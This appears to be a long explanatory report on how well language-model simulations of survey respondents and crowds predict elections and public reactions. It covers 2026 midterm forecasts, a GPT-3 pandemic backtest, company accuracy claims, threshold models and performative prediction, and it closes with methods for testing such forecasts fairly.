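| Average lean, in points | 5.7 too Republican | 3.8 too Republican |
| Correct winners, out of 14 | 9 | 10 |

The lean explains much of the difference in accuracy. A squared RMSE is the sum of two parts:

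$$\text{RMSE}^2 = (\text{average error})^2 + (\text{spread of errors around that average})^2$$

The spread is √(8.3² − 5.7²), or about 6.0 points, for the simulation and about 5.1 for the polls. These are the errors that would have remained after correcting for each method's lean. With only 14 races, the 0.9-point difference could easily be due to chance, and so could one extra winner. The difference in lean is larger, but it comes from a single election in which most states moved the same way.

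Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it had a commercial interest in the simulation doing worse than the polls. After the election, it advertised that national polls using its data had come within about 2 points of the House vote, while the polling averages missed by more than 4. Verasight also built the simulation, and a company with the opposite interest might have built a better one, but it used a leading model and documented its method publicly. The returns were preliminary, from two days after the vote, but both methods leaned Republican, so later counting would push their average errors in the same direction.

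Because Verasight fitted its personas to the 2024 result, its forecast should also beat one that simply repeats that result. *Best and worst pollsters in GOP midterms bloodbath* (Stevenson, 2026) reports that Democrats won all six Senate races that the Cook Political Report had rated as toss-ups, in Alaska, Iowa, Kansas, Maine, Ohio and Texas. Donald Trump had carried all of those states except Maine by at least 11 points in 2024, so repeating the 2024 margins would have missed by more than 11 points in each of the other five. Across Verasight's 14 races, that method's RMSE was therefore probably well above 8.3.

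The simulation seems to have predicted a good part of the swing to the Democrats. Some of that accuracy may be due to real respondents' answers, though, because Pew's party identification figures came from 2026 surveys and GPT-6-sol's training data may have included early polls.

The polls were more accurate than the simulations even in a bad year for polling. In *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did*, Morris (2026) reports that Democrats beat their final polling averages by 3.5 points on average, compared with a typical miss of 2.8 points since 1998. Morris, who also co-wrote Verasight's Senate test, mostly blames how pollsters guessed who would vote. Many relied on whether people had voted before, so they gave too little weight to new voters. Among people who skipped the 2024 election and voted in 2026, 71% chose Democrats for the House and 25% chose Republicans.

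Verasight's simulation made its largest errors for young people, independents and people who had not voted in 2024. It usually got the direction of differences between groups right (a correlation of 0.79 with a large survey of voters) but made those differences too small. The first silicon samples showed that a model can do well with personas whose past vote nearly determines their next one, but other voters often decide elections.

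### A national forecast that leaned the other way

Political scientists at Amsterdam and Oxford made a separate forecast of the same midterms, published as *Polling Without People* in *PS: Political Science & Politics* (Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues, 2026). They simulated one week of polling on the House elections, using personas with biographies, memories of major events and, in some cases, recent news. For each persona, the model generated several stages of reasoning before answering whether the persona would vote, and for whom.

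The simulation put Democrats ahead by 18.7 points, when the polling average had them ahead by 8.7. Jonaitis and colleagues judged their estimate against the polls and listed "leftward bias" among the method's persistent problems. But Morris reports that Democrats were on track to win the national House vote by about 14 points, which makes the forecast look better:

| Forecast of the Democrats' national margin | Forecast | Miss |
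|---|---|---|
| Simulation by Jonaitis and colleagues | +18.7 | 4.7, too Democratic |
| Polling average | +8.7 | 5.3, too Republican |
| Same as the 2018 midterms | +8.6 | 5.4, too Republican |
| Same as the 2024 presidential vote | −1.5 | 15.5, too Republican |

The simulation came 0.6 points closer than the polls, but this is one number from one election, and the lead would disappear if the final count moved by a third of a point. A forecast that repeated the result of 2018, the previous midterm under the same president, would have been nearly as accurate as either, though it is easy to pick a good precedent afterwards. The average of the simulation and the polls, 13.7, is almost exactly right, but that is also easy to notice in hindsight.

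Compared with personas that had only demographic facts, the more detailed personas moved the estimate towards the Democrats, which was the right direction. Personas that read the news also leaned further towards the Democrats than those that did not, although Jonaitis and colleagues describe the uncertainty as substantial.

The two simulations missed in opposite directions, one by 5.7 points and the other by 4.7. They covered different races and used different designs, so some disagreement is natural. Still, correcting Verasight's Senate forecasts for the left lean found in the *PS* study would have made them worse. The lean seems to depend at least as much on how researchers build the personas as on any fixed political bias in language models.

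### When the model has read the polls

A forecast made before the outcome is known can still come mostly from sources the model has read, such as polls. In October 2026, for *I Asked Ten AIs to Call the Midterms*, the newsletter writer Wheeler (2026) asked ten chatbots to forecast the winners directly, without personas. When told to read the polls and betting markets first, all ten correctly said that Democrats would take both the House and the Senate. Without that reading, six of the ten said that Republicans would keep the Senate.

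This was an informal test with one answer from each chatbot, but it fits an objection in Silver Bulletin's *AI polls are fake polls*. Unlike a poll, a simulated sample collects no new information about what people think, so it can only rework the model's training data and what the researcher puts into the prompt. For an American Senate race, that material includes many polls by other people. The ministry might find two old surveys on organ donation and nothing on deemed consent.

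Elections also involve the same parties each time, and most people vote as they did before, whereas the ministry wants to know how people will react to something they have never had to judge.

### A pandemic the model had never heard of

The best test of that kind is *In Silico Sociology* (Kozlowski, Kwon and Evans, 2024), which used GPT-3 to examine whether anyone could have foreseen how liberals and conservatives would divide over masks, vaccines and lockdowns. GPT-3's training text ended in October 2019, a few months before COVID-19 became known, so it included a good deal about American politics and nothing about the pandemic.

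Each prompt began with a statement by either a strong liberal who had voted for Hillary Clinton or a strong conservative who had voted for Donald Trump. It then mentioned a pandemic caused by a new coronavirus and a controversy over one issue, such as whether masks should be compulsory. GPT-3 completed a sentence that began with words such as "I believe this is a". The researchers covered 49 issues in 179 wordings and ran each wording 500 times for each side, producing 179,000 completions.

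Software scored each completion by whether its meaning was closer to a phrase such as "good idea" or to its opposite. Kozlowski and colleagues counted a forecast as correct if the simulated liberals and conservatives differed in the same direction as real Americans did in surveys, which happened in 84% of cases. The simulated liberals were more supportive of vaccination, mask mandates and closing businesses, while the simulated conservatives more often wanted to leave such decisions to individuals.

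This is the closest any test has come so far to predicting a moral and social reaction to a new event. Arguments about masks and vaccines were partly about what people owe to strangers and what a government may demand of them, and GPT-3 could not have been trained on surveys about these measures. The founder of the polling firm Convergent Opinion told the New Statesman (2026) that a language model would have no reference point for something truly bizarre, such as party leaders running around Westminster in chicken costumes and hitting people. The COVID-19 result suggests that a model can have more reference points for a new event than it seems, because vaccines, government orders and appeals to personal freedom all existed before the virus.

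The direction of the partisan split was also less obvious in 2019 than it seems now. Kozlowski and colleagues point to research linking conservatism with fear of death, dislike of uncertainty and disgust at contamination, all of which might have made conservatives more cautious than liberals. Republicans had been more worried than Democrats about Ebola in 2014. Some liberals had long distrusted vaccines as unnatural products of profit-seeking companies, and conservatives had been more willing to trade liberty for safety after the attacks of September 2001.

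GPT-3 did follow that alternative path on a few questions. Its simulated conservatives were more in favour than its simulated liberals of requiring proof of vaccination on planes and in restaurants, and more likely to say that people should fear the virus. When the researchers prompted it to explain this fear, the conservative completions often described the virus as a foreign weapon. Some liberal completions said there was little to fear because the government and scientists would handle it. Kozlowski and colleagues suggest that such errors may mark points where history could have gone differently. That may be useful to a historian, but the errors would still mislead a ministry that used the forecasts to plan.

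### Would a simple rule do as well?

Kozlowski and colleagues show that GPT-3 did far better than chance. A harder test would compare it with the simple rule that liberals will support government measures that protect people and conservatives will prefer to leave the choice to individuals. Liberals and conservatives had already split this way over gun control, health care and motorcycle helmets.

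This rule predicts the right direction for compulsory masks, vaccine mandates, opt-outs and business closures, which together make up most of the questions. It is also right about proof of vaccination, which GPT-3 got wrong. It is wrong about travel bans, which Democrats were less likely than Republicans to support. GPT-3's answers on travel bans were mixed but slightly favored the right direction. Nobody seems to have scored the rule on all 49 issues, but it would probably match or beat GPT-3's 84%.

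Many of the issues are also similar, such as requiring masks in stores and requiring them in schools. A method that predicts one of these correctly will usually predict the others correctly, so the 49 issues are much weaker evidence than 49 unrelated ones would be.

GPT-3's answers mostly followed the right rule, though it had no instruction about which rule applied. The choice was not obvious. A political psychologist in 2019 might reasonably have assumed that conservatives fear threats and contamination more and would therefore want stricter measures, which would have been wrong about nearly everything. GPT-3's result is a real success, though a smaller one than predicting 41 separate facts would be.

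The study also correctly predicted only the direction of the difference between the parties. It does not show how many people on each side would object to a mask, how angry they would be, or when the parties would divide, and the earliest surveys found relatively little division between them. If the ministry ran the same test on deemed consent, it might learn that religious conservatives will like the rule less than secular liberals do, which it could probably have guessed. It would still not know whether to expect four thousand objections or four million.

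### Testing an old model after the event

The answers could not have been in GPT-3's training data, but the researchers knew them. When they published the study in 2024, they already knew which measures governments had tried and which had caused arguments. Someone forecasting in 2019 would first have had to think of asking about masks in shops.

The prompts contained some of this knowledge. Each described the measure in question as controversial and said that the pandemic had become one of the biggest political issues. The personas were strong partisans who called the other party a disaster for the country. GPT-3 only had to predict which side would take which position. In January 2020, a large part of a forecaster's task would have been predicting whether Americans would divide by party at all.

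As in any backtest, the choice of prompts and scoring could also have favoured the known outcome. Kozlowski and colleagues limited this risk by reporting results for many wordings and by checking their method on 37 established issues, including abortion and immigration. It gave the right direction on 35 of them. Still, if GPT-3 had failed badly, the study might never have been published, whereas a published forecast stays on record however it turns out.

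Forecasts about other new events have been less accurate. Semafor's *No people, no problem* (2024) quotes a Harvard study in which ChatGPT relied too heavily on familiar party differences when predicting reactions to events after its training, including the war in Ukraine. A model that has learned how the parties usually divide may exaggerate that divide on an issue that doesn't follow the usual pattern. One pandemic and one war are too few cases to show how often this happens.

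### What companies have published

Companies that sell simulated respondents have every opportunity to build a record, since their clients pay them for predictions. The clearest public example comes from Aaru, a startup that creates thousands of simulated voters from census data, gives each one hundreds of traits, and supplies them with news that such people might read. On the eve of the 2024 presidential election, Chua (2024), in *An AI polling startup makes its predictions for the 2024 US election*, published Aaru's probabilities for seven swing states and three Senate races. These are the chances it gave to the candidates who went on to win:

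| Race | Winner | Aaru's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona | Trump | 73% |
| North Carolina | Trump | 62% |
| Georgia | Trump | 62% |
| Wisconsin | Trump | 49% |
| Pennsylvania | Trump | 48% |
| Nevada | Trump | 47% |
| Michigan | Trump | 37% |
| Nebraska, Senate | Fischer | 94% |
| Montana, Senate | Sheehy | 93% |
| Ohio, Senate | Moreno | 46% |

Aaru had the right favourite in three of the seven states and in five of the ten races. Counting favourites treats a forecast of 49% as simply wrong, so forecasters often use the Brier score, which for races like these is the average of $(1-p)^2$, where $p$ is the probability given to what happened. A perfect forecast scores 0, and saying 50% every time scores 0.25. Aaru scored 0.23 on the seven states and 0.19 on all ten races, mostly because it was very confident, and right, about two Senate races. This is a little better than saying 50% every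 time, but the seven states tend to move together, so they are closer to one test than to seven.

*AI polling company defends wrong predictions on the US election* (Mendoza, 2024) reports that Aaru's co-founder Cameron Fink defended its forecast, which slightly favored Harris, by telling Semafor that "a coin flip is a coin flip". That is fair, and well-known forecasters who used real polls had also given Harris slightly better odds. But a forecast so close to 50% can't count as either a failure or a success, so it doesn't support Fink's further claim that AI polling was "still more accurate" than traditional polling. Aaru's earlier projection, which Semafor reported in September 2024, was less ambiguous. It had Harris winning the popular vote by 4.2 points. She lost it by about 1.5, so the projection was off by about 5.7 points, though opinion may have shifted in the meantime.

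The same article opened by reporting that Aaru had predicted the result of a Democratic primary in New York to within 371 votes. The primary took place in June and the article appeared in September, so readers heard about the forecast only after it had proved right. If a company's forecasts are typically off by 5 points, about 8% of them will land within half a point of the result by luck alone. A company that makes 20 such forecasts has about an 81% chance of getting at least one that close, and it can then tell journalists about that one.

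Claims about past elections are weaker still. StatSocial sells digital twins based on people's observed online behaviour, and its sales sheet, *The proof behind the panel* (2026), advertises a result "within 0.7 pts" of the 2024 popular vote for both candidates. The sheet came out well after the vote and doesn't give a date for the estimate. The twins gave Trump 49.2% and Harris 49.1%, compared with 49.9% and 48.4% in the count. Verasight and most election analysts measure error on the margin between the candidates, where the twins missed by 1.4 points. Someone who expected a tie and guessed 49% for each would have missed by 0.9 and 0.6 points, nearly as close as the twins.

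StatSocial also reports an average error of 3.3 points over 30 studies, all measured against published sources, such as Pew, Gallup and the census, that the model may have been trained on. StatSocial claims in the sheet to match the accuracy of a probability panel (a randomly recruited survey panel), but the sheet's comparison lists an error of 1 to 3 points for such panels.

Simile, the company that members of Park's team founded, does not seem to have published any dated forecast that outsiders could score. It has still attracted investment, and Dina (2026), in *Simile raises $200M to survey AI ‘twins’ of real consumers*, reports that the funding round valued the company at two billion dollars. An overview in the Chinese business publication Huxiu, *AI模拟赛道升温* (2026), describes 400,000 twins that Simile built for the pharmacy chain CVS to help more patients take their medicine as prescribed.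 It also reports that Aaru reproduced a complicated survey by the consultancy EY in a single day, with results close to the original. The speed is useful to some clients, but the EY survey already existed. Huxiu warns that reproducing the past differs from predicting the future, and that the industry has no common standard of accuracy.

Nobody outside these companies knows how many unpublished forecasts they have made. The number could be in the thousands, because a simulated poll can take less than a minute and the clients include large corporations and political campaigns. Semafor found that the vast majority of Aaru's clients were keeping quiet about using it. Even when a client publishes results, readers may not realize that the respondents were simulated. In 2024 the think tank Heartland Forward hired Aaru to find out what people in nine states thought about artificial intelligence,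 and news coverage of the results passed over the use of simulated respondents.

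## Can simulated crowds predict how a society reacts?

An election result is a total of votes cast in secret, so a simulation that predicts every vote correctly also predicts the result. Protests, boycotts and similar reactions are different because people watch each other before deciding. If deemed consent became controversial, some people would object regardless of what others did, while others would object only after hearing that half their street had.

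### One person in a hundred

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter gave each person a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person joins in. He imagined 100 people milling around in a square, one at each threshold from 0 to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join in. Those two are enough for the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

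If one person's threshold were 2 instead of 1, the first person would still break the window, but nobody would join a single rioter, so the riot would end there. Newspapers would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens with one troublemaker, although the two crowds are almost identical.

Suppose a model predicts thresholds of 0 to 99 for the second crowd. It is right about 99 people and off by one for the other. Its mean absolute error is 0.01, and its predictions correlate with the real thresholds at more than 0.9999. Yet it forecasts 100 rioters when there is only one.

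The spread of thresholds can matter as much as the average. If $r_t$ is the share of the crowd rioting at step $t$, and $F(r)$ is the share of people whose threshold is $r$ or lower, then

$$r_{t+1} = F(r_t),$$

and the riot stops growing when $F(r) = r$. Granovetter tried thresholds that follow a bell curve with an average of 25. As he raised the standard deviation to about 12.2, the final number of rioters crept up to six. Just beyond that point it jumped to nearly 100.

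This is a problem for simulated respondents, whose answers usually vary too little. If the real standard deviation is 15, the formula predicts a riot that nearly everyone joins. A model with the right average but only 70% of the spread would have a standard deviation of 10.5 and would predict about one rioter. The 70% figure comes from the survey answers of Park and colleagues' demographic personas. Survey answers aren't thresholds, so the example illustrates the problem but can't show how large it is in practice.

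Chance also affects whether a crowd riots. Granovetter imagined a city where every threshold from 0 to 99 is equally common, and where random groups of 100 people gather. In 37% of these groups, nobody has a threshold of 0, so nothing happens. In another 14%, one person starts but nobody has a threshold of 1, so nobody joins. About half of the gatherings therefore end with one rioter or none, although the city as a whole would riot. Even someone who knew every threshold in the city could give only the probability that the next gathering would riot.

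Real crowds may be less sensitive to small differences in people's thresholds than Granovetter's model suggests. The people in his model follow their thresholds exactly. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) lets them make occasional mistakes, acting too early or holding back about 3% of the time on average. Without mistakes, about a quarter of the 100-person crowds at Granovetter's tipping point reached nearly full participation, and the rest failed. With mistakes, practically all of them reached it, because someone eventually filled the gap at which the riot had stalled. Groups of ten remained hard to predict, as did some larger crowds with few natural instigators, where the outcome depended on whether somebody started by accident.

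So a national reaction doesn't necessarily depend on one person. But to predict a particular reaction, a forecaster has to know whether it is near a tipping point, and they can't tell that from average opinion.

### Eight copies of one music market

Threshold models are theoretical, and researchers can rarely observe how else a real reaction might have gone. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) addressed this by running several separate copies of the same music market. They recruited 14,341 people, mostly through a website for teenagers, and let them listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands.

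Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The others also saw how often earlier participants had downloaded each song. The researchers randomly divided this second group into eight "worlds", each with its own download counts starting at zero. In the first experiment, the songs appeared in random order on a grid. In the second, they appeared in a column with the most popular at the top, which made other people's choices harder to ignore.

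In both experiments, all eight worlds had bigger hits and bigger flops than the group that chose independently. The hits also differed from world to world, more so in the second experiment. Salganik and colleagues used a song's popularity in the independent group as a measure of its quality. By that measure, the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

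The eight worlds had the same songs and interchangeable participants, so more information about the songs or participants could not have explained why the charts differed. Digital twins that perfectly reproduced everyone's musical taste, but nothing else, would have predicted the same chart for all eight worlds.

People probably hold firmer views on organ donation than on an unknown band, which should make them harder to sway. But participants in the experiment could not talk to each other and saw no advertising or reviews, and Salganik and colleagues expect social influence to be far stronger in real markets.

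### Building a crowd out of language models

Multi-agent simulations try to include this influence by letting simulated people react to each other. In *Simulating and Experimenting with Social Media Mobilization Using LLM Agents*, Shirani and Bayati (2025) gave 20,000 agents profiles from American census data and placed them at random in a real network of Twitter accounts. They then used a small model to adjust whom each agent followed and to select its interests and close friends. They used another model to assign each agent a political leaning and a general tendency to vote or not.

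The simulation ran for 30 rounds, each representing a day before an election. A language model keeps no memory between prompts, so whenever an agent logged in, the software put the agent's profile and recent activity in the prompt. It then showed the agent up to five posts, with priority to accounts the agent followed. The agent could like a post, reply to it, or follow or unfollow its author. The agent also rated how likely it was to vote, from 0 to 4, and decided when to log in next. Some agents wrote new posts. On election day, each agent voted or abstained.

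Shirani and Bayati modelled their simulation on an experiment with 61 million Facebook users during the 2010 US midterm elections. Some users saw a reminder to vote, and others also saw the faces of friends who had already voted. The version with friends worked much better on Facebook, and a similar message that named accounts the agents followed worked better on them too.

The effects in the simulation differed greatly in size from those on Facebook. Seeing the social message directly raised turnout by 3.9% in the simulation, compared with about 0.4% on Facebook, according to Kwok (2025) in *Researchers Build a Virtual World to Run Experiments Over and Over*, an article from Stanford's business school. The indirect effect, on people who had not seen the message but had friends who did, was much smaller in the simulation than on Facebook. Shirani suggests that agents give a message their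 full attention, whereas people scroll on to a post about football and forget it. He also suggests that real relationships are deeper: "if I see my wife vote, that means a lot to me."

The agents were therefore influenced too easily by a message and too little by each other. The second error is more serious for predicting a collective reaction, because the reason to simulate a crowd is to capture how people influence each other.

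Even predicting the right direction is only modest evidence. The Facebook study is famous and appeared in 2012, so the models may have learned its results in training. Shirani and Bayati also instructed the agents to engage more with posts that followed accounts had written or liked, so some of the social influence came from the instructions.

### Other checks against real people

*Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (Li, Wertz and colleagues, 2026) tested ways of getting people to engage with reliable news. Its 13,835 agents, all running on GPT-4o-mini, browsed feeds of 40 real Twitter posts. At first, news accounted for 1.1% of the agents' likes, comments, reposts and follows. Adding two news posts to each feed raised this to 7.6%, and putting them at or near the top raised it to 40.8%.

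Li and colleagues compared the effect of adding news with the effect found in an earlier field study of real users. Both effects went in the same direction and were similar in size per unit of added news. But the field study measured a different outcome, how much news people watched, and the comparison did not cover the much larger effect of moving posts to the top. That larger effect may partly reflect how a language model processes a long prompt. The agents also read real posts instead of each other's, so the study mainly tests 13,835 separate reactions rather than the behavior of a crowd.

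Ljubiša Bojić's benchmark, *Can you out-predict the AI?*, also tests separate reactions, but it compares the predictions with the answers of particular people. In Serbia, 1,511 participants completed a survey and reacted to 56 real social media posts. Then 27 language models predicted those reactions from personas based on the survey. The choice of model changed accuracy by up to 13 points, while more detailed personas barely helped.

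The hardest task was predicting whether a given person would like a post that was new to the system. GPT-5.2 was the best language model at 67%, but a simple text classifier, which learns which words tend to go with which reactions, scored slightly higher at 69%. The classifier has to be trained on real reactions, so it could not replace the language model where none exist. Still, most of the models' apparent understanding of people may come from the wording of the posts and personas.

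For a ministry expecting trouble, it is more worrying that the models predicted 67.9% of reactions correctly for positively framed posts but only 54.8% for negative ones. If every agent in a simulated network has the same weakness, each will also pass on too little anger to the next. Bojić's participants did not interact, so the benchmark can't show how large that combined error would be.

### Familiar patterns and particular cases

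In the music experiment, social influence made hits bigger in every world, so people could have learned to predict that effect, but nobody could have reliably predicted which middling song would become a hit in a particular world. Researchers have so far tested simulations mostly on the first kind of prediction. They did so in the Facebook comparison and in the COVID-19 study, where GPT-3 predicted which party would favour masks but not how fierce the argument would become. The ministry needs the second kind, because it wants to know whether a particular scandal will set off a wave of objections.

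A simulation can also produce a familiar pattern for the wrong reason. *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (2026) attributes polarization in simulated networks to how researchers construct the personas. One common method uses a survey in which people rated parties and movements from 0 to 100. Researchers list everything a person rated 10 or lower as something the persona hates, and everything rated 90 or higher as something it loves. If agents built from such lists divide into hostile camps, that is weak evidence that real people would.

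Instructions can also rule out an outcome. *LLM-Agent-based Social Simulation for Attitude Diffusion* (2026) describes agents that post about an immigration march held in Dublin in April 2025. The agents receive news about the march during the run, so the simulation reconstructs a past event instead of forecasting one. The prompt also tells them to change their views gradually, not overnight. This makes each agent more believable, but it can exclude the overnight change that is possible in a crowd near one of Granovetter's tipping points.

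Human experts also struggle to predict social change. *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* describes a tournament in which 86 teams of social scientists registered monthly forecasts for the coming year. On average, they were no more accurate than the combined guesses of 802 members of the public or simple statistical rules such as using the historical average. The more accurate teams tended to use simpler models and rely on past data.

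A simulated crowd has one advantage over these methods, because researchers can run it hundreds of times and count how often a few objections grow into many. That count would be a sensible forecast for an event with several possible outcomes. But it would be right only if the agents influenced each other about as much as people do, and in the Facebook comparison they did not.

### When the forecast changes the outcome

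Suppose the ministry publishes its forecast that 2% of adults will object. This may encourage some people who thought they were alone to object too. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that such reactions make accurate economic forecasting impossible. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) explains that reactions to a forecast can make it either more or less accurate. A video site that predicts a visitor will like a video displays it prominently, which makes a click more likely. A forecast of light traffic, however, attracts drivers and fills the road.

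Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon, writing in the same year, replied that a forecaster can allow for the reaction. Let $R(x)$ be the percentage of adults who object after the ministry publishes a forecast of $x$. The forecast comes true if

$$R(x) = x.$$

Suppose 2% of people would object if the ministry published no forecast, and each percentage point in a published forecast adds half a point to that share. If the ministry forecasts $x$%, the percentage who object is then $R(x) = 2 + 0.5x$. A forecast of 2% would be too low, because 3% would object. The ministry can publish an accurate forecast of 4%, since 4% would then object.

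Such a number must exist if the outcome has a minimum and a maximum, as any percentage does, and if $R$ is continuous, so a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump. Simon's argument uses a square with the forecast along the bottom, the outcome up the side, and a diagonal on which the two are equal. Any line drawn from the left edge to the right edge without lifting the pencil must touch the diagonal somewhere.

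Moral controversies may well break the condition of continuity, because organisations and crowds often respond to a forecast all at once or not at all. For example, transplant charities might launch a large campaign only if the ministry forecasts that 10% or more of adults will object. If 5% object after a campaign and 12% object without one, no forecast can be correct. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance*, a 2023 paper, notes that some writers think social reactions are so rarely continuous that the 1954 result hardly ever applies.

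*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that forecasts can be right on average despite such jumps, if forecasters see many similar cases and may choose between forecasts at random. In the example, the ministry could publish 9.9% five times out of seven and 10% the other two times. On average, 10% of adults would object, almost exactly as forecast. But each forecast would be off by about two points or by five, and a country changes its donor law only once. The paper also shows that forecasts can be right on average in this way while explaining none of the variation in outcomes.

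More than one forecast can also be correct. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that there is exactly one correct forecast when people react less than one-for-one, as in the example where each forecast point added half a point. People who follow a crowd can react much more strongly. Suppose everyone in Granovetter's square believes a published forecast of how many will riot, and their thresholds average 25 with a standard deviation of 10.5. A forecast of one rioter produces about one, and a forecast of 100 produces 100. Either forecast would be correct, but the forecaster would have helped determine the outcome by publishing it.

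*Leading the Herd Astray* reports an experiment with 12,207 participants in which researchers inverted songs' download counts, so that unpopular songs looked popular. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, though the market as a whole did not come to match the false counts.

*A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) points out that a forecaster who wants to allow for all this must know $R$, including how far people will believe the forecast. The outcome also depends on how many people are "trackers", who do what they expect others to do, and how many are "hermits", who do the opposite. *Price as Focal Point* (2026), a paper on prediction markets, argues that forecasts are most likely to be self-fulfilling when no other source, such as a poll, gives a different figure, and most likely to be self-defeating when the leading side relaxes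 or the trailing side mobilises.

For deemed consent, the ministry would know little of this. Its forecast might be the only one available, and if the controversy were about whether to trust the government, people would also disagree about whether to trust its figures. The ministry could try to estimate $R$ by showing the forecast to its simulated crowd, but the estimate would depend on how strongly the agents influence each other, which the Stanford simulation got wrong.

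Keeping the forecast secret prevents the public from reacting to it, but the ministry will still react. If a simulation predicts that a hospital scandal will set off a wave of objections, ministers may apologise early and tighten the rules. If the objections then never come, nobody will be able to tell whether the forecast was wrong or the ministers' response prevented them.

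## How to test a claim that a system predicts human reactions

The health ministry can test a forecast without changing the outcome if a third party keeps the forecast sealed. Suppose a company gives the national statistics office a sealed file containing its prediction of the number of objections, and nobody opens the file until the first year is over. Neither the public nor the ministers can react to the forecast, and the company can't edit it. For a fair test, the ministry and the company also have to agree beforehand on what the company is predicting and what would count as success.

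### State the target and let someone else choose the questions

"The public will react badly" is almost impossible to disprove, because somebody always reacts badly. A testable version is that 38% of adults living in the country will choose "oppose" in a random-sample survey during the two weeks after the announcement. If the ministry wants to predict objections, the target should be the number of forms on the register after a year. If it wants to predict the effect of a letter, the target should be the difference between people who received it and people who did not, because a system can give realistic answers and still get the effect wrong.

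A company that chooses its own test questions can pick ones it expects the model to get right. To address this, Verasight invited pollsters and market researchers to submit questions in December 2025, and asked them of 2,000 American adults and a model.

Questions written after the event can also hint at their answers. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) examined several question sets used to test models, including one generated from news reports, which mostly cover things that happened. One of its questions, which hardly anyone would ask in advance, was whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Paleka and colleagues judged that over 90% of the questions in that set were this specific. Even weak classifiers could get more than 80% of the set's yes-or-no questions right by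 using cues in the wording.

### Fix the forecast before anyone knows the outcome

Paleka and colleagues also show how a question in a backtest can give away its answer. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100, and a researcher gives that question to a model in 2025. If the model can use the fact that the researcher already has the answer, it can work out that the answer is "no", because she would not have turned 100 until 2026. At least 3.8% of the questions in one published set and 10% in another had similar flaws.

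Restricting a model's web searches to earlier dates doesn't reliably keep out later information. Websites update old pages without changing the date, and search engines rank old pages using current knowledge. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" and allowed only results from before December 2018, the results prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became widely known only during the pandemic.

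A model's training data may also include events from after its stated cutoff. GPT-4o's official cutoff was October 2023, but when Paleka and colleagues told it that the cutoff was November, it gave the correct date of a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping on 15 November. It may have guessed, since in October newspapers were already discussing a visit. Paleka and colleagues recommend using only events from after the model's release, or at least a few months after its stated cutoff. Instructing a model to ignore later events is no substitute, because models can't reliably identify which of their knowledge dates from after a given day, according to *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026).

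A forward forecast avoids these problems if the company records how it made it. The record should include the model's exact version and training cutoff, the full prompt, the source of the personas, the number of runs, how the company combined the answers, and anything the model found on the web. Otherwise the company could switch models and still advertise the old one's results.

A company that makes this claim also has to publish every forecast, including the misses. If it wants to keep the forecasts confidential for a while, it can publish a hash of each one, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the file. But it could publish a hundred hashes and later reveal only the ten best forecasts, so it should number the forecasts and commit to revealing all of them.

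### Choose baselines that could win

A forecast that is off by 5 points may be excellent or useless, depending on how well simpler methods do. Different baselines test different parts of a company's claim:

| Baseline | What a system shows by beating it |
|---|---|
| The last known value, or the average of similar past cases | It can predict changes, or differences between cases |
| A regression on real people's answers | The model adds something to the facts in the personas |
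| A current poll | It could replace a survey |
| The average of several human forecasters | It is better than asking experts |
| The same model, asked directly for the percentage | The simulated people add something |

The second baseline is often the hardest to beat. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) compared four models with a lookup table that predicts each person will give the most common answer among real people with the same demographics. On ten questions about American social attitudes, the best result for any model was a tie with the table. On 16 questions about values in 63 countries, every model was 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate than the table. The table requires real answers to the same question, so it can't be used for questions that haven't been surveyed. But a company that demonstrates its system on existing surveys should have to beat the table.

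Chen, Zhu and Zheng also measured how often a company relying on the simulation would target the wrong group. It would have done so in 50% to 72% of cases. For a buyer, this rate may be more informative than an average error.

Simulated people often predict reactions no better than asking the same model directly, which takes almost no effort. *Distribution-First Population Simulation* (2026) finds that independent simulated people cluster on the model's default answer, and recommends predicting the whole distribution of answers first, then assigning those answers to characters.

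"More accurate than the polls" can mean several things, because polls vary so much in accuracy. In Stevenson's comparison of final polls in the six toss-up Senate races of 2026, the average error on the margin ranged from 2.1 points for the New York Times and Siena to 7.15 for Emerson. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Emerson polled only four of the six races. Still, a company that waited until after the election to choose a poll for comparison could make its own predictions look better by choosing Emerson.

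A baseline can also contain fabricated data. *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS* (Innovating for the Public Good, 2026) reports that the firm Wedgewood Polls admitted in October to fabricating survey data. Several major polling averages had included its numbers, and one later removed 17 of its polls. Chatbots had also used the firm's polls in answers about 15 races, so the same fake data could have distorted both a model's forecast and the baseline used to test it. Similarly, a model that matches human forecasters may simply have drawn on their forecasts.

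### Score the size of the errors

For events that either happen or don't, a tester can use the Brier score, as with Aaru's election forecasts. With $p_i$ for the stated probability of an event, and $o_i$ equal to 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't, the general formula for $n$ forecasts is

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

A company that gives an 80% chance of a protest scores 0.04 if the protest happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, where lower is better. Exaggerating makes the expected score worse. If the true chance is 70%, a forecaster who says 70% can expect a score of 0.21, compared with 0.25 for saying 50% and 0.30 for saying 100%.

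A low score can still be worthless. If one announcement in ten leads to protests, someone who says "10%" every time will score 0.09 without knowing anything about the individual announcements. A skill score takes this into account by comparing the system's average squared error with the baseline's:

$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{\text{system's mean squared error}}{\text{baseline's mean squared error}}$$

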